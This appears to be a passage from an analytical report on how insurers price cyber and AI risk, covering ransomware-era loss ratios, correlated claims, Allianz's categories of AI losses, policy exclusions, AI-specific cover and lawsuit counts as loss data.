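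Insurers did not agree on what the losses would be. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that a Chubb executive expected claims over what companies published online, while Ty Sagalow at AIG was thinking of lost income after a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it fails. To price this, Sagalow assumed that a policyholder would prove lost income just as it would after a fire. His team then asked technology executives how such an attack would compare with a fire in length and frequency, a comparison he later called "a complete guess."

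Insurers could afford to guess because they sold few policies, with low limits, and sold them partly to collect claims data. AIG reportedly had $100 million in sales and a loss ratio of 11%, so its first prices, like those of the boiler insurers, were far too high. Some early insurers also inspected their customers' security. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers with a certified security audit, and one insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses.

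Audits cost too much for small customers, and many insurers replaced them with questionnaires. More insurers entered the market, and customers favoured those with the shortest forms and the fewest demands. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for two decades this competition stopped well-informed insurers from using what they knew.

### What the filed prices rested on

In much of the United States, insurers must file their policies and prices with state regulators. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Sasha Romanosky, an economist at RAND, and his colleagues used these filings to study how insurers set prices for cyber insurance and whether they could tell riskier clients from safer ones.

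The pricing formulas varied a great deal. According to a passage from the study reproduced in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017), many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, while others adjusted for revenue or assets, industry and policy limits. The more sophisticated formulas also used answers about security from the questionnaires, which makes them look a lot like fire schedules.

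The numbers in the formulas had weak support. According to Woods and Wolff, the study found that insurers told regulators they relied on surveys and publicly reported breaches, estimates or guesses, competitors' prices, underwriters' own experience, and prices borrowed from other lines. One insurer said it had had no claims in three years, but that could reflect a small number of policies rather than a low risk.

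Researchers had better data on breaches than on controls. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses an analysis of over 12,000 cyber events, in which an information company had about 0.015 breaches a year, with a median cost of $170,000. An insurer can't use the product of those figures, $2,550 a year, as an expected loss cost, because that depends on the mean, which can be many times the median in data this skewed. For the effect of security controls, the paper uses a separate study's estimate that a firewall cuts losses by 80%, which did not come from claims data.

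None of this seemed urgent, because cyber insurance was profitable. Woods and Wolff cite figures from the broker Aon that put the median cyber loss ratio in 2018 at 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. Cyber prices were more than adequate by the overall test that boiler and fire insurers had used.

### Ransomware and the old record

Until about 2018, the typical expensive cyber claim came from a large company that had lost customers' payment card numbers and faced lawsuits. Some insurers learned from these claims that bringing in a lawyer early was the best way to limit litigation costs, and many organised their help for policyholders around that.

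Then criminals turned to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Suppose an insurer covers a small manufacturer that holds almost no personal data. When the main threat was data breaches, the manufacturer was an excellent risk, since thieves had little to steal and nobody would sue. But a factory that can't run without its computers is a good target for extortion. The insurer could learn little about this customer from its old claims, even though they accurately described breaches.

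The table follows the US market through the change. No single source covers every year. The figure for 2018 is Aon's median, and those for 2019 and 2020 are regulators' averages for the twenty largest insurers, from Insurance Journal (2021). For 2021 it is an average, weighted by premium, of fourteen large insurers that Woods and Wolff list. The next two years come from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*, and the last two from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by Reinsurance News. Premium per policy is total premium divided by policies in force, both from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). (NAIC is the association of US state insurance regulators.)

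| Year | Loss ratio | Premium per policy | Change in premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35% | – | – |
| 2019 | 44.6% | $680 | – |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $685 | +1% |
| 2021 | about 67% | $1,288 | +88% |
| 2022 | 45% | $1,856 | +44% |
| 2023 | 42% | $1,659 | −11% |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $1,621 | −2% |
| 2025 | 53.0% | – | – |

Premium per policy is only a rough guide to prices, because more than half of the policies are small additions to other policies, and the mix changes. Direct reports of rate changes are less complete. Ayers quotes regulators citing increases of 15% to 50% from the last quarter of 2020. Sources disagree about when rates began to fall. NAIC's report cites one broker's finding that rates fell in the last quarter of 2024 for the first time in seven years, and another's that global rates had dropped 22% since mid-2022. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees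 Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best had counted eight straight quarters of cuts by early 2026.

The shock is easiest to measure in 2020, because premium per policy hardly changed that year. The loss ratio rose from 44.6% to 66.9%, so losses per policy increased by about half. Most insurers failed to predict this. One told researchers that it had overhauled its ransomware model afterwards, "from my understanding and not from real data".

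Higher prices explain most of the recovery in 2022. Losses per policy were roughly $680 in 2021 and $695 in 2022, if earned premium is taken as the average of the current and previous years' written premium. Insurers were therefore paying out about as much per policy while charging far more. They had also raised deductibles and capped some kinds of payment, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), so the underlying harm may have grown. Woods and Wolff thought it too early to say whether insurers had learned to prevent losses, since the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted the gangs.

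### What the claims count includes

Insurers reported 33,561 cyber claims for 2023 and about 46,900 for 2024. The number of policies stayed almost the same, so frequency rose from about 7.7 claims per 1,000 policies to 10.7. Both counts are far above the conventional standard of 1,082 claims.

The claim counts are an imperfect measure of how often losses occur. According to the 2025 NAIC report, insurers closed 28,555 claims without payment and 9,941 with payment. For excess policies, which pay only after the policies beneath them run out, unpaid claims outnumbered paid ones by more than 20 to 1. Large companies often build a "tower" of such policies from several insurers and probably notify all of them when something goes wrong, so one breach can appear in the statistics as several claims.

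The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused losses under policies that never mentioned cyber attacks, and Leung and colleagues describe how Lloyd's of London then pushed insurers to cover or exclude such attacks explicitly. Until they did, some losses from cyber attacks were recorded under other lines of insurance, so they are missing from cyber insurance data. Insurers were also slow to pool their data. Major carriers formed a shared data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, and NAIC's figures had no breakdown by state before 2024.

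Figures for recent years are also incomplete, because claims by third parties, such as customers suing over a breach, take longer to settle than a company's own losses. AM Best found that these third-party claims rose 30%, so the 53% for 2025 may still increase. In 2020 insurers raised prices as soon as losses rose, but this time prices were still falling as the loss ratio rose.

### Whether claims showed which controls work

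By 2021 many insurers had begun to require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers could have reduced the surge in ransomware by agreeing on such requirements earlier. This is plausible on engineering grounds, but the claims evidence offers much less support for it.

One insurance start-up scanned its policyholders' networks from outside and warned them of weaknesses that ransomware gangs used. Woods and Wolff report that its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020. But they give no comparison group, and attacks can rise or fall within six months for reasons unrelated to the warnings. Another start-up found that companies using Google Workspace had the fewest incidents, but those companies may also be younger, smaller or more careful, which could explain the difference.

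Loss ratios also differed widely between insurers. Hartford Fire (a different company from the boiler insurer) had a loss ratio between 11% and 32% in every year from 2018 to 2024, while AIG's ranged from 36% to 131%. Luck is unlikely to keep a large insurer's ratio that low for seven years, but the ratio can't show whether Hartford Fire chose safer customers, charged more for the same risk or covered less.

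A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that the answers may be wrong. A company may say it uses multi-factor authentication when some of its accounts lack it. If it is then attacked through one of those accounts, an insurer that doesn't check will record a loss despite the control, making the control look less effective than it is. With enough of these errors, even a very large claims record would be misleading. Outside scans and data from cloud providers avoid some of them, though many insurers that use these sources still send questionnaires.

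### How insurers got by without the data

Cyber insurers relied on exposure assessment, scenarios, catastrophe models and reinsurance before they had extensive claims data, and Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, expects insurance for AI agents to develop similarly. The commercial record partly supports this optimism. Trout notes that cyber insurance has been profitable overall, even including the ransomware years. US premiums grew from about $4.1 billion in 2020 to $9.1 billion in 2024.

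His account may give the models too much credit. Woods and Wolff discuss published disaster scenarios and catastrophe models mainly for the period after 2018, when the market was already two decades old. Insurers got through the early years by keeping limits low and prices well above losses. As the market grew, reinsurers took on much of the risk, receiving about half of all premiums by 2020. These methods helped insurers survive a mistake but gave them no warning of ransomware.

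CSIS faults the cyber insurance market for never developing a way to verify customers' security controls. It draws on a harsher assessment by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. They also argue that insurers may have helped finance ransomware gangs by routinely reimbursing ransoms. CSIS slightly overstates its case when it says that insurers never gained tools to see inside their customers' security. Some now receive data directly from cloud providers, although these arrangements came late and covered few customers.

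The two accounts are compatible because Zhu writes about how insurers stayed in business, while Schwarcz and Wolff write about whether insurers prevented losses. Cyber insurers had little commercial reason to find out which precautions work as long as customers could switch to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

### How quickly old claims lose their value

The standard of 1,082 claims assumes a constant frequency. Suppose instead that the true frequency drifts at random, by a typical amount *d* each year as a share of its level. An insurer that estimates today's frequency from *n* claims that are *k* years old then has two sources of error. Chance in the old count contributes a variance of 1/n, and drift since then adds about k × d². The old record is worth as much as this number of current claims:

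Equivalent current claims = 1 / (1/n + k × d²)

If claim frequency drifts by 5% a year, 1,082 claims from two years ago are about as informative as 170 current ones. If it drifts by 30%, they are only as informative as between five and six. At that rate, collecting more old claims hardly helps, because even an infinite number would be less informative than six current ones. A drift of 30% isn't extreme for a digital risk, given that cyber losses per policy rose by about half in 2020.

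AI risk may change faster than cyber risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of reported AI incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, with an index of AI use, which grew by about 350% a year. On these figures, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 80% in two years, and an insurer that relied on the 2023 rate in 2025 would have overestimated frequency fivefold. According to the report, the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more costly, so the insurer could have overestimated or underestimated total losses.

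The models themselves change within months. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, according to its announcements, launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June and Fable 5.2 in November. Moffatt's small dispute with Air Canada took fifteen months to reach an order. If a model is replaced after five months, and the claims from each error arrive evenly over the following two years, the insurer will have received only about a tenth of the eventual claims by the day of the replacement, because the errors will be two and a half months old on average. At that pace, there will have been five replacements by the time the last claim arrives.

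Claims involving an older AI model can still be informative after a new one comes out, because companies don't all switch at once and the new model may keep many of the old one's faults. Claims that depend mostly on how a company uses AI, such as whether anyone checks a refund before it goes out, should stay informative for longer than claims caused by a quirk of one version. An insurer can tell these two kinds of claims apart only if its files record which model was in use and what checks were in place.

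### Many claims from one cause

A shared cause makes claims less informative even when they are recent. Take *n* claims whose sizes vary equally, and suppose that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. When one is unusually large, the others tend to be slightly larger too. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the claims were independent. For estimating the average, they carry the information of a smaller number of independent claims, known as the effective sample size:

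Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 claims and a correlation (ρ) of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. It is this small because the weak correlation applies to almost 500,000 pairs of claims. With 10,000 claims, it is still just under 20, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers worldwide. There was no attacker, and the affected companies had little in common besides the software. Trout cites an estimate from the modelling firm CyberCube, made within a week, that insured losses could reach $1.5 billion. The industry could absorb that loss, which was about a tenth of the year's global cyber premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts total US losses at tens of billions of dollars. Insurers avoided most of these losses partly because a standard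 cyber policy typically covers only outages of eight hours or longer.

Insurers can learn a fair amount about severity from the outage claims, such as how long different businesses take to recover and what a lost day costs them. But the claims provide only one observation of how often a widely used security product fails everywhere at once. An insurer that treated them as ordinary claims would conclude that outages had suddenly become common, while leaving them out as an anomaly would mean assuming that such a failure won't happen again.

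CSIS argues that each organisation's own systems limit cyber losses, while losses from a defect in an AI model have no such limit. The CrowdStrike outage is evidence against the claim about cyber losses, and CSIS itself uses the outage elsewhere to show how one defect can spread. AI seems likely to extend a problem that cyber insurers already have.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers that use the same AI model to read contracts. The provider updates the model, and the new version misreads a common date format. Law firms miss deadlines, retailers let leases lapse and hauliers pay penalties. Over the next eighteen months, the insurer receives 600 claims from different trades, under several kinds of policy. If the files don't record which model was used, the claims look like 600 separate mistakes, and the square-root rule gives them a credibility of 0.74. Counting them as one event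 lowers it to about 0.03. The provider may have fixed the fault within a week, in which case the insurer would be raising its prices for a problem that no longer exists.

Real customers would not all be hit equally, because some would be using an older version and others would have staff who checked the dates. Woods and Wolff make a similar point about cloud computing, where no outage by early 2024 had affected all of a single provider's data centres. But the effective sample size depends heavily on the number of separate providers. If 1,000 claims divide evenly among three providers, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group and none between groups, the effective sample size is about 57. With a hundred providers, it would be about 690. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

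Cyber insurers found small firms easier to model than large ones because small firms buy similar, off-the-shelf systems. Companies that run the same AI model are even more alike. This makes their safeguards easier to compare, but it also makes it more likely that one fault will produce claims from all of them.

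## What insurers' own AI claims show

Some insurers have begun to look for AI in their own claims files. The most detailed public account comes from Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's business-insurance arm, which published a report on AI losses on 19 November 2026. AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss, but the company says it is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, according to its press release, republished in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). In some of these claims, accident victims blame faulty AI safety systems in vehicles. In others, shareholders accuse executives of misleading them about AI.

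Allianz adds that these cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million. Hinton reads this as $100 million per case, though the press release could also mean a combined total. Either way, the figure is a forecast for the whole industry, not a sum Allianz has paid.

The current total of AI losses is unknown, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Allianz*, a German news report, though its headline describes them as growing rapidly. The growth figures in the press release are counts of lawsuits and of incidents compiled at MIT, not data from Allianz's claims files.

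### Four kinds of AI loss

Allianz sorts AI losses into four categories by the part AI played. The table gives a case for each. The last column, added for this report, lists an exposure measure that an insurer could use to turn a count of such losses into a rate.

| Category | AI's part in the loss | Case | Possible exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Primary cause, through a wrong output, decision or action | A truck's driver-assistance system allegedly missed a vehicle in its blind spot | Miles driven with the system on |
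| AI-related | Material factor in a loss with wider business or legal causes | Investors sue over "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about a company's AI | Listed companies, weighted by market value |
| AI-accelerated | Helps someone commit fraud or a cyber attack | A deepfake video call led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send £20 million to thieves | Payments that staff can authorise |
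| AI-dependency | Did not cause the event, but reliance on it made the loss longer or costlier | An outage stopped the AI that ran a retailer's warehouses | Hours of outage at firms that rely on AI |

An insurer that counts only direct losses would include one of these four cases. In an invented example, an insurer's files for a year contain 10 direct, 20 AI-related, 150 AI-accelerated and 20 AI-dependency claims. It could truthfully report 10 AI claims or 200. If the AI-accelerated fraud claims alone doubled, the count of all four types would rise to 350 while the direct count stayed at 10.

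The broad count is useful to an insurer that wants to know how much money AI might cost it, but it is a poor guide to how often AI systems make mistakes. Arup could have lost the same money without using any AI itself, and better testing of its own software would not have prevented the loss. An AI-washing suit depends on what executives told investors and what happened to the share price, and it can arise whether the product works well, works badly or hardly exists.

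Dependency losses are the hardest to measure. In the retailer's case, which Allianz handled, the outage hit a supply-chain platform where the company used AI for forecasting, stock control and warehouse work. Distribution centres went back to paper, staff picked the wrong products, stock records became inaccurate and deliveries were late. Michael Daum, who heads Allianz's centre for AI claims, says the reliance on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

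To check that, someone would have to estimate what the same outage would have cost a retailer without the AI. If the retailer lost $8 million and would have lost $3 million with the older system, depending on the AI added $5 million to the loss. But the adjuster, who investigates the claim for the insurer, can settle it for $8 million without working out the other two numbers.

The categories also overlap with older ones. Hinton gives the example of a facial recognition tool that violates people's privacy. An insurer could count the resulting claim as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

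### Why AI's part goes unrecorded

An adjuster has to find out whether the policy covers a loss and how much to pay. Often neither depends on whether AI was involved. Suppose a clerk wires money to a thief who sounded like the finance director on the phone. The company claims under its crime policy, and the adjuster confirms that the call was fraudulent and the money is gone. If the policy covers impersonation, it makes no difference whether the thief cloned the director's voice or was a good mimic. Finding out which would cost money, and there may be no recording of the call.

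Cyber claims have the same problem. Allianz's web article *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" of losses in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Insurers increasingly assume, for example, that criminals use AI to write phishing messages and malware, but they can't always verify it.

In other cases the policyholder doesn't know that AI was involved either, because employees use public chatbots, or AI features inside ordinary software, without official approval. If a junior consultant copies a wrong figure from a chatbot into a client's report, the client's claim will be for negligent advice. The partner who answers the insurer's questions may never learn where the figure came from, and the consultant has good reason not to tell them.

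These claims end up under cyber, crime, product liability, or directors' and officers' (D&O) cover, which pays when people sue a company's leaders over their decisions. Most insurers have no system for recording whether AI contributed to them. The top-20 ranking could also miss AI's contribution, because a ranking of loss causes normally puts each loss under one heading. AI could contribute to a twentieth of the losses under every heading and still not appear in the list.

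Allianz is building a framework that will track AI as a cause of loss across all its lines of business. When insurers adopt such systems, their counts of AI claims will jump. If an insurer goes from marking 10% of the claims that involve AI to marking 40%, its count will quadruple without any change in the risk. To measure a trend from before the switch to after it, insurers would have to apply the new rules to a sample of old files.

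### How to test the iceberg claim

Daum believes that confirmed AI losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." Allianz sells cover and advice to companies that worry about such losses, so it gains if they believe him. Allianz's statement that AI is outside the top 20 is more credible because it does not help sales.

Daum could easily be right, but there would be few confirmed losses whether most AI losses were hidden or few had occurred. Allianz and other insurers could use their own data to distinguish between these explanations in at least three ways.

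An insurer could start by drawing, say, 1,000 closed claims at random from its cyber, crime, D&O and product liability lines. Reviewers who did not know how the claims had been labelled would use written criteria to decide whether AI was involved, answering "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". If every answer was "no", the insurer could be 95% confident that AI was involved in fewer than about 0.3% of its closed claims in those lines. If the reviewers found 50 AI claims and the original labels had identified only two of them, the insurer would have missed about 24 for each one it identified. If they also could not tell in another 300 cases, the true share in the sample would lie somewhere between 5% and 35%.

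An insurer could also compare customers who use AI heavily with similar customers who use it little. If AI causes many hidden losses, the heavy users should have more claims in total, however those claims are labelled. The comparison needs a lot of data. If light users make 20 claims per 1,000 policies a year and AI raises that by a tenth, to 22, the insurer would need about 82,000 policy-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would also have to know which customers use AI, and adjust for differences in the customers' size and trade.

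This second test measures AI's net effect on losses, which may be smaller than the hidden losses, or even negative if AI prevents more losses than it causes. Allianz's claims analysis found materially lower costs from data breaches and business interruption at organisations that use AI to prevent or detect trouble. For example, one AI tool might help a company avoid a ransomware attack while another causes it to lose a client. Its insurer would need the net effect to set a price and the two separate effects to give useful safety advice.

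Daum also expects losses to lag behind adoption, with a wave of claims still to come. Allianz could test this by publishing its AI claim counts by year of event and updating them annually. If the count for 2024 events had hardly grown by the end of 2027, delay would explain little of the 2024 shortfall.

Besides missing some AI losses, insurers may count losses that AI did not cause. The truck accident is an AI loss only if the driver-assistance system actually failed. An adjuster who assumes that criminals write most phishing messages with AI will sometimes mislabel a claim. A review of old files should therefore check claims with an AI label as well as those without one.

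### What insurers say they know

Few other insurers have published as much as Allianz. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants. CSIS quotes the association's warning that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". The association explained that insurers are remote from their customers' use of AI, often can't tell whether a customer uses it in ordinary business, and collect little information about it when they sell a policy. So Lloyd's underwriters mostly lacked counts of both AI losses and the customers using AI, which they would need to calculate a loss rate. CSIS also reports that boards at Lloyd's rank AI second only to geopolitical risk, but that ranking is presumably also based on opinion.

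In February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies that use generative AI, 100 in each of six countries (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). About 35% reported inaccurate or misleading output, and 29% reported inconsistent responses.

The published figures don't give the number of failures at each company or what they cost, so they are not loss rates. Still, they help to explain Allianz's ranking. If a third of business users had already encountered false output by early 2025, AI errors were common, but few of them can have led to a claim that an insurer recognised. Staff probably caught many of the errors before they did damage, and many others must have cost too little to claim for.

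Jia and colleagues also assessed generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria. CSIS is inconsistent about which three generative AI fails outright. The key judgments in its paper list maximum possible loss, information asymmetry and loss frequency, but a later passage replaces loss frequency with average loss. The later list matches what Jia and colleagues wrote. They consider frequency hard to estimate at present, because data are limited and the risk depends on context, but they expect enough losses "in the mid-term".

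The difference matters because a risk that failed the frequency criterion might never produce enough events for insurers to learn from. Jia and colleagues expect the events to occur, and worry more about how large the losses could be and whether insurers can verify what their customers are doing. They also call their ratings subjective and open to debate, so CSIS is too definite when it treats the assessment as a test that AI has failed.

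On average loss, CSIS lists outcomes ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot error to 1.5 billion US dollars for Anthropic's copyright settlement, and concludes that a premium for such a risk would be a guess. The range is real, but the list mixes a direct error, a deepfake fraud, a dispute over training data and a defamation suit for which the figure is the plaintiff's demand. Fire losses also range widely, from a scorched kitchen to a destroyed factory, and insurers handle this by treating homes and factories separately. They can't yet separate AI risks in the same way because they have too few labelled claims of each kind.

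### Silent cover

Most of these claims reach insurers through silent cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists many ways this could happen. In one scenario, a professional firm gives a client wrong AI-generated advice, and the client claims under the firm's professional liability policy. In another, a lender's AI discriminates between applicants. In a third, directors rely on a faulty AI analysis for a strategic decision, the share price drops and investors sue. In a fourth, a bank's AI fails to detect money laundering, and the bank faces fines and claims.

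In each scenario, the insurer may pay for an AI loss that it never considered when it set the price. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. Customers may be relying on this cover without checking it. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and larger companies believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI.

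One advantage of silent cover for learning is that the insurer investigates the claim, pays it and keeps the file, so reviewers can later check whether AI was involved. If the policy excludes the loss and the customer never reports it, there is no claim file to check.

### Exclusions

American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, has a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, which took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance providers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed wording that removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

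These figures describe permission to exclude AI, which insurers may not use. AIG obtained approval but said it had no current plans to apply the exclusion. According to CSIS, people in the market generally agree that today's blanket policies cover AI.

CSIS also overstates how much insurers already exclude. It draws on a table by Jia and colleagues, adapted from the broker Aon, that sets 14 AI perils against eight lines of insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The table in the Geneva Association's report shows 83 exclusions, 19 combinations with limited cover and 10 with full cover. A customer can remove any of the 83 exclusions by buying an addition to the policy. Many of them have little to do with insurers retreating from AI. Employment liability policies, for instance, don't normally cover patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved.

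Exclusions change an insurer's claims record in ways that are easy to misread. Suppose 10,000 policyholders make 200 AI claims a year, or 20 per 1,000. Half of them are heavy users of AI who make 30 claims per 1,000, and half are light users who make 10. The insurer then adds an AI exclusion to every policy but lets customers buy the cover back. If only the heavy users do so, the insurer will receive 150 claims the next year. An analyst who still divides by 10,000 policies will conclude that frequency has fallen by a quarter. One who correctly divides by the 5,000 policies that still cover AI will get 30 per 1,000 and might conclude that frequency has risen by half, although the underlying risk in each group is the same as before.

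The Geneva Association's survey suggests that real customers would also sort themselves this way, though less completely. Companies that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, were more eager to buy insurance. The claims on AI policies may therefore come from a riskier group than AI users in general.

Exclusions also give policyholders and plaintiffs a reason not to mention AI. A policyholder who mentions a chatbot may lose cover. Under Berkley's wording, an allegation that AI was involved could be enough to exclude a claim, so a plaintiff who wants the insurer to pay has a reason to describe an AI error as simple negligence. Insurers, however, have a reason to look for AI, since finding it can allow them to refuse payment. Exclusions might therefore lead insurers to investigate AI's role more often than they do under silent cover, though mostly in disputed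 claims and without needing to establish the full cost.

### Losses that policyholders and developers keep

A deductible keeps small losses out of an insurer's files, which can hide most everyday AI errors. Suppose losses from these errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000, so that small losses are common and large ones rare. The share that exceeds a deductible *D* is then e^(−D/10,000). The insurer would hear of about 82 in every 1,000 losses with a deductible of $25,000, and about seven with a deductible of $50,000. An insurer that knows the shape of the distribution can correct for the missing losses, but it would have to learn that shape from losses that mostly go unreported.

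Frontier AI developers bear some of the largest losses themselves. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, far less than the multibillion-dollar claims against it. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent. Even if a captive keeps excellent records, other insurers can't learn from them unless the parent shares them.

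Developers also pass losses on to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that pays $20,000 a year for a model and loses $500,000 because of a fault in it could recover at most $20,000. It might claim the rest from its own insurer. Many deployers could do the same after one fault, and their claims would be scattered among insurers that don't know the claims share a cause. Copyright is an exception, because the main developers promise to compensate customers for copyright claims against them. Those losses collect with the developers, to whom insurers provide the least cover.

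Confidential settlements hide losses from competitors and researchers, who may know only that a lawsuit ended. An insurer that pays towards a settlement knows the amount and can use it in its own pricing. Because there are so few large AI claims, each insurer would gain a good deal from seeing the others' files, but pooling the files would require the consent of parties who may have settled partly to keep the matter quiet.

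### Insurers that name AI in the policy

A few insurers are doing the opposite. Munich Re sells a product called aiSure to companies that make or use AI. Its experts examine the system, and the price is based on the model's measured error rate. One version covers the customer's own financial losses when the AI fails, even if no one sues.

Testing an AI tool gives the insurer information that a liability claim doesn't. Suppose a tool makes 80 errors in a test on 10,000 mortgage applications. If the errors are independent, the insurer can estimate the error rate, 0.8%, with a standard error of about 11% of its value. It would need 80 claims to estimate a claim frequency equally well, and those could take years to arrive. The insurer also knows the exposure exactly. It still has to find out what an error costs and whether live applications resemble those in the test.

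Other insurers cover AI more broadly. Armilla AI, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's syndicates, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when it hallucinates (presents false statements as fact). In China, PICC is piloting a policy for AI-generated content that infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policies for customers that develop their own generative AI. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI before agreeing to insure the customer. If Beazley keeps the answers for all its customers, including those who never make a claim, it will have some of the exposure data that the Lloyd's Market Association found missing.

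Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers start with small pilots and learn from them, much as the first cyber insurers did. But insurers have little experience with AI cover so far. Jia and colleagues described the market as nascent in October 2025, and their list of products includes no claim counts or loss ratios. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer and calls the products boutique. The insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, so by early December even its first one-year policies with that cover had more than six months left.

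Insurers' early results will also be hard to generalise. Munich Re's experts choose which systems to insure, and a company that agrees to an inspection probably has a better system than one that refuses. That would make the claims look better than those of the market as a whole, but heavy users of AI are keen to buy cover, which would have the opposite effect. Insurers could estimate both effects if they kept records of the applicants they turned down and those who decided not to buy.

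## Lawsuits and fraud reports as records of AI losses

Because insurers have so few AI claims in their own files, some have turned to public records. At a panel covered by The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked whether insurers should estimate the frequency and severity of losses from lawsuits or connect to customers' AI systems and stress-test them. Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability cover at Lloyd's, chose lawsuits, though Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls its dataset thin. Lawsuits usually make clear what the AI is supposed to have done but seldom what it cost. The other large public source is the FBI's annual count of online crime. The fraud reports it draws on give the cost but are unreliable about whether AI was involved.

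### How many lawsuits there are

The most quoted figure is a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2021 to 2025, with the total passing 700. It comes from Testudo's database, which Hill and Pocock used in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re report written with Testudo and MIT. Summaries of the report differ on whether the percentage applies to filings (*Gallagher Re*, 2026, on Captive.com) or to the cumulative total (CSIS). Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that yearly growth rose from 59% in 2024 to 137% in 2025.

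If these percentages describe new filings, plaintiffs filed roughly 150 suits in 2024 and 350 in 2025. If they describe the running total, plaintiffs filed about 110 in 2024 and 400 in 2025. At least half of the suits date from 2025 on either reading, but new filings rose 137% that year on the first reading and about 270% on the second.

Other trackers list far fewer suits. Ocean Tomo, an intellectual property consultancy, counts more than 350 AI suits, 84 of them new in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) summarises a study of 168 cases in federal district courts, 94 of them from 2025. Testudo's number for that year is about four times as high, presumably because it includes more kinds of suit and more courts. An insurer that took its frequency from one tracker and its average settlement from another could misestimate its expected losses by a factor of four from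 that mismatch alone.

Many of the suits don't concern an AI error. In Testudo's data, patent infringement accounts for 11.9% of cases, copyright for 11.2%, and personal injury, which here mostly means privacy violations, for 10.2%. A patent suit is usually a dispute over who owns an invention, and the AI may have worked perfectly. OpenAI is also a defendant in 71 of the 168 cases in the federal study, and insurers can learn very little from those suits about the thousands of ordinary companies that might buy AI cover.

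Filings can also rise because suing gets easier. Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that, according to one law firm, employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025 as chatbots made it easier to draft the papers. The same chatbots can help someone who wants to sue over a chatbot, although these employment suits were not about AI.

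### From a filing to a payment

A filing is a plaintiff's demand on a defendant. It becomes an insurance claim only if the defendant asks an insurer to pay, and the sum in the complaint becomes a loss only if someone pays it. But a defendant has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Testudo sells a "claims-made" policy, which covers demands that arrive during the policy period, and designed it largely to defend customers against lawsuits. For that kind of cover, the number of filings is quite a good guide to how often claims occur but a poor guide to how much they cost.

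Reinsurance News, citing earlier Testudo data, reports that settlements in AI cases average about $4 million. An insurer that multiplied this average by the number of suits filed could overestimate losses, because some suits are dismissed. For example, if 100 companies were sued, 60 might spend $200,000 each on lawyers and have their suits dismissed, while the other 40 might spend $1 million each on lawyers and then settle for an average of $4 million. The total would be $212 million, but the insurer would have expected $400 million, even without counting legal fees.

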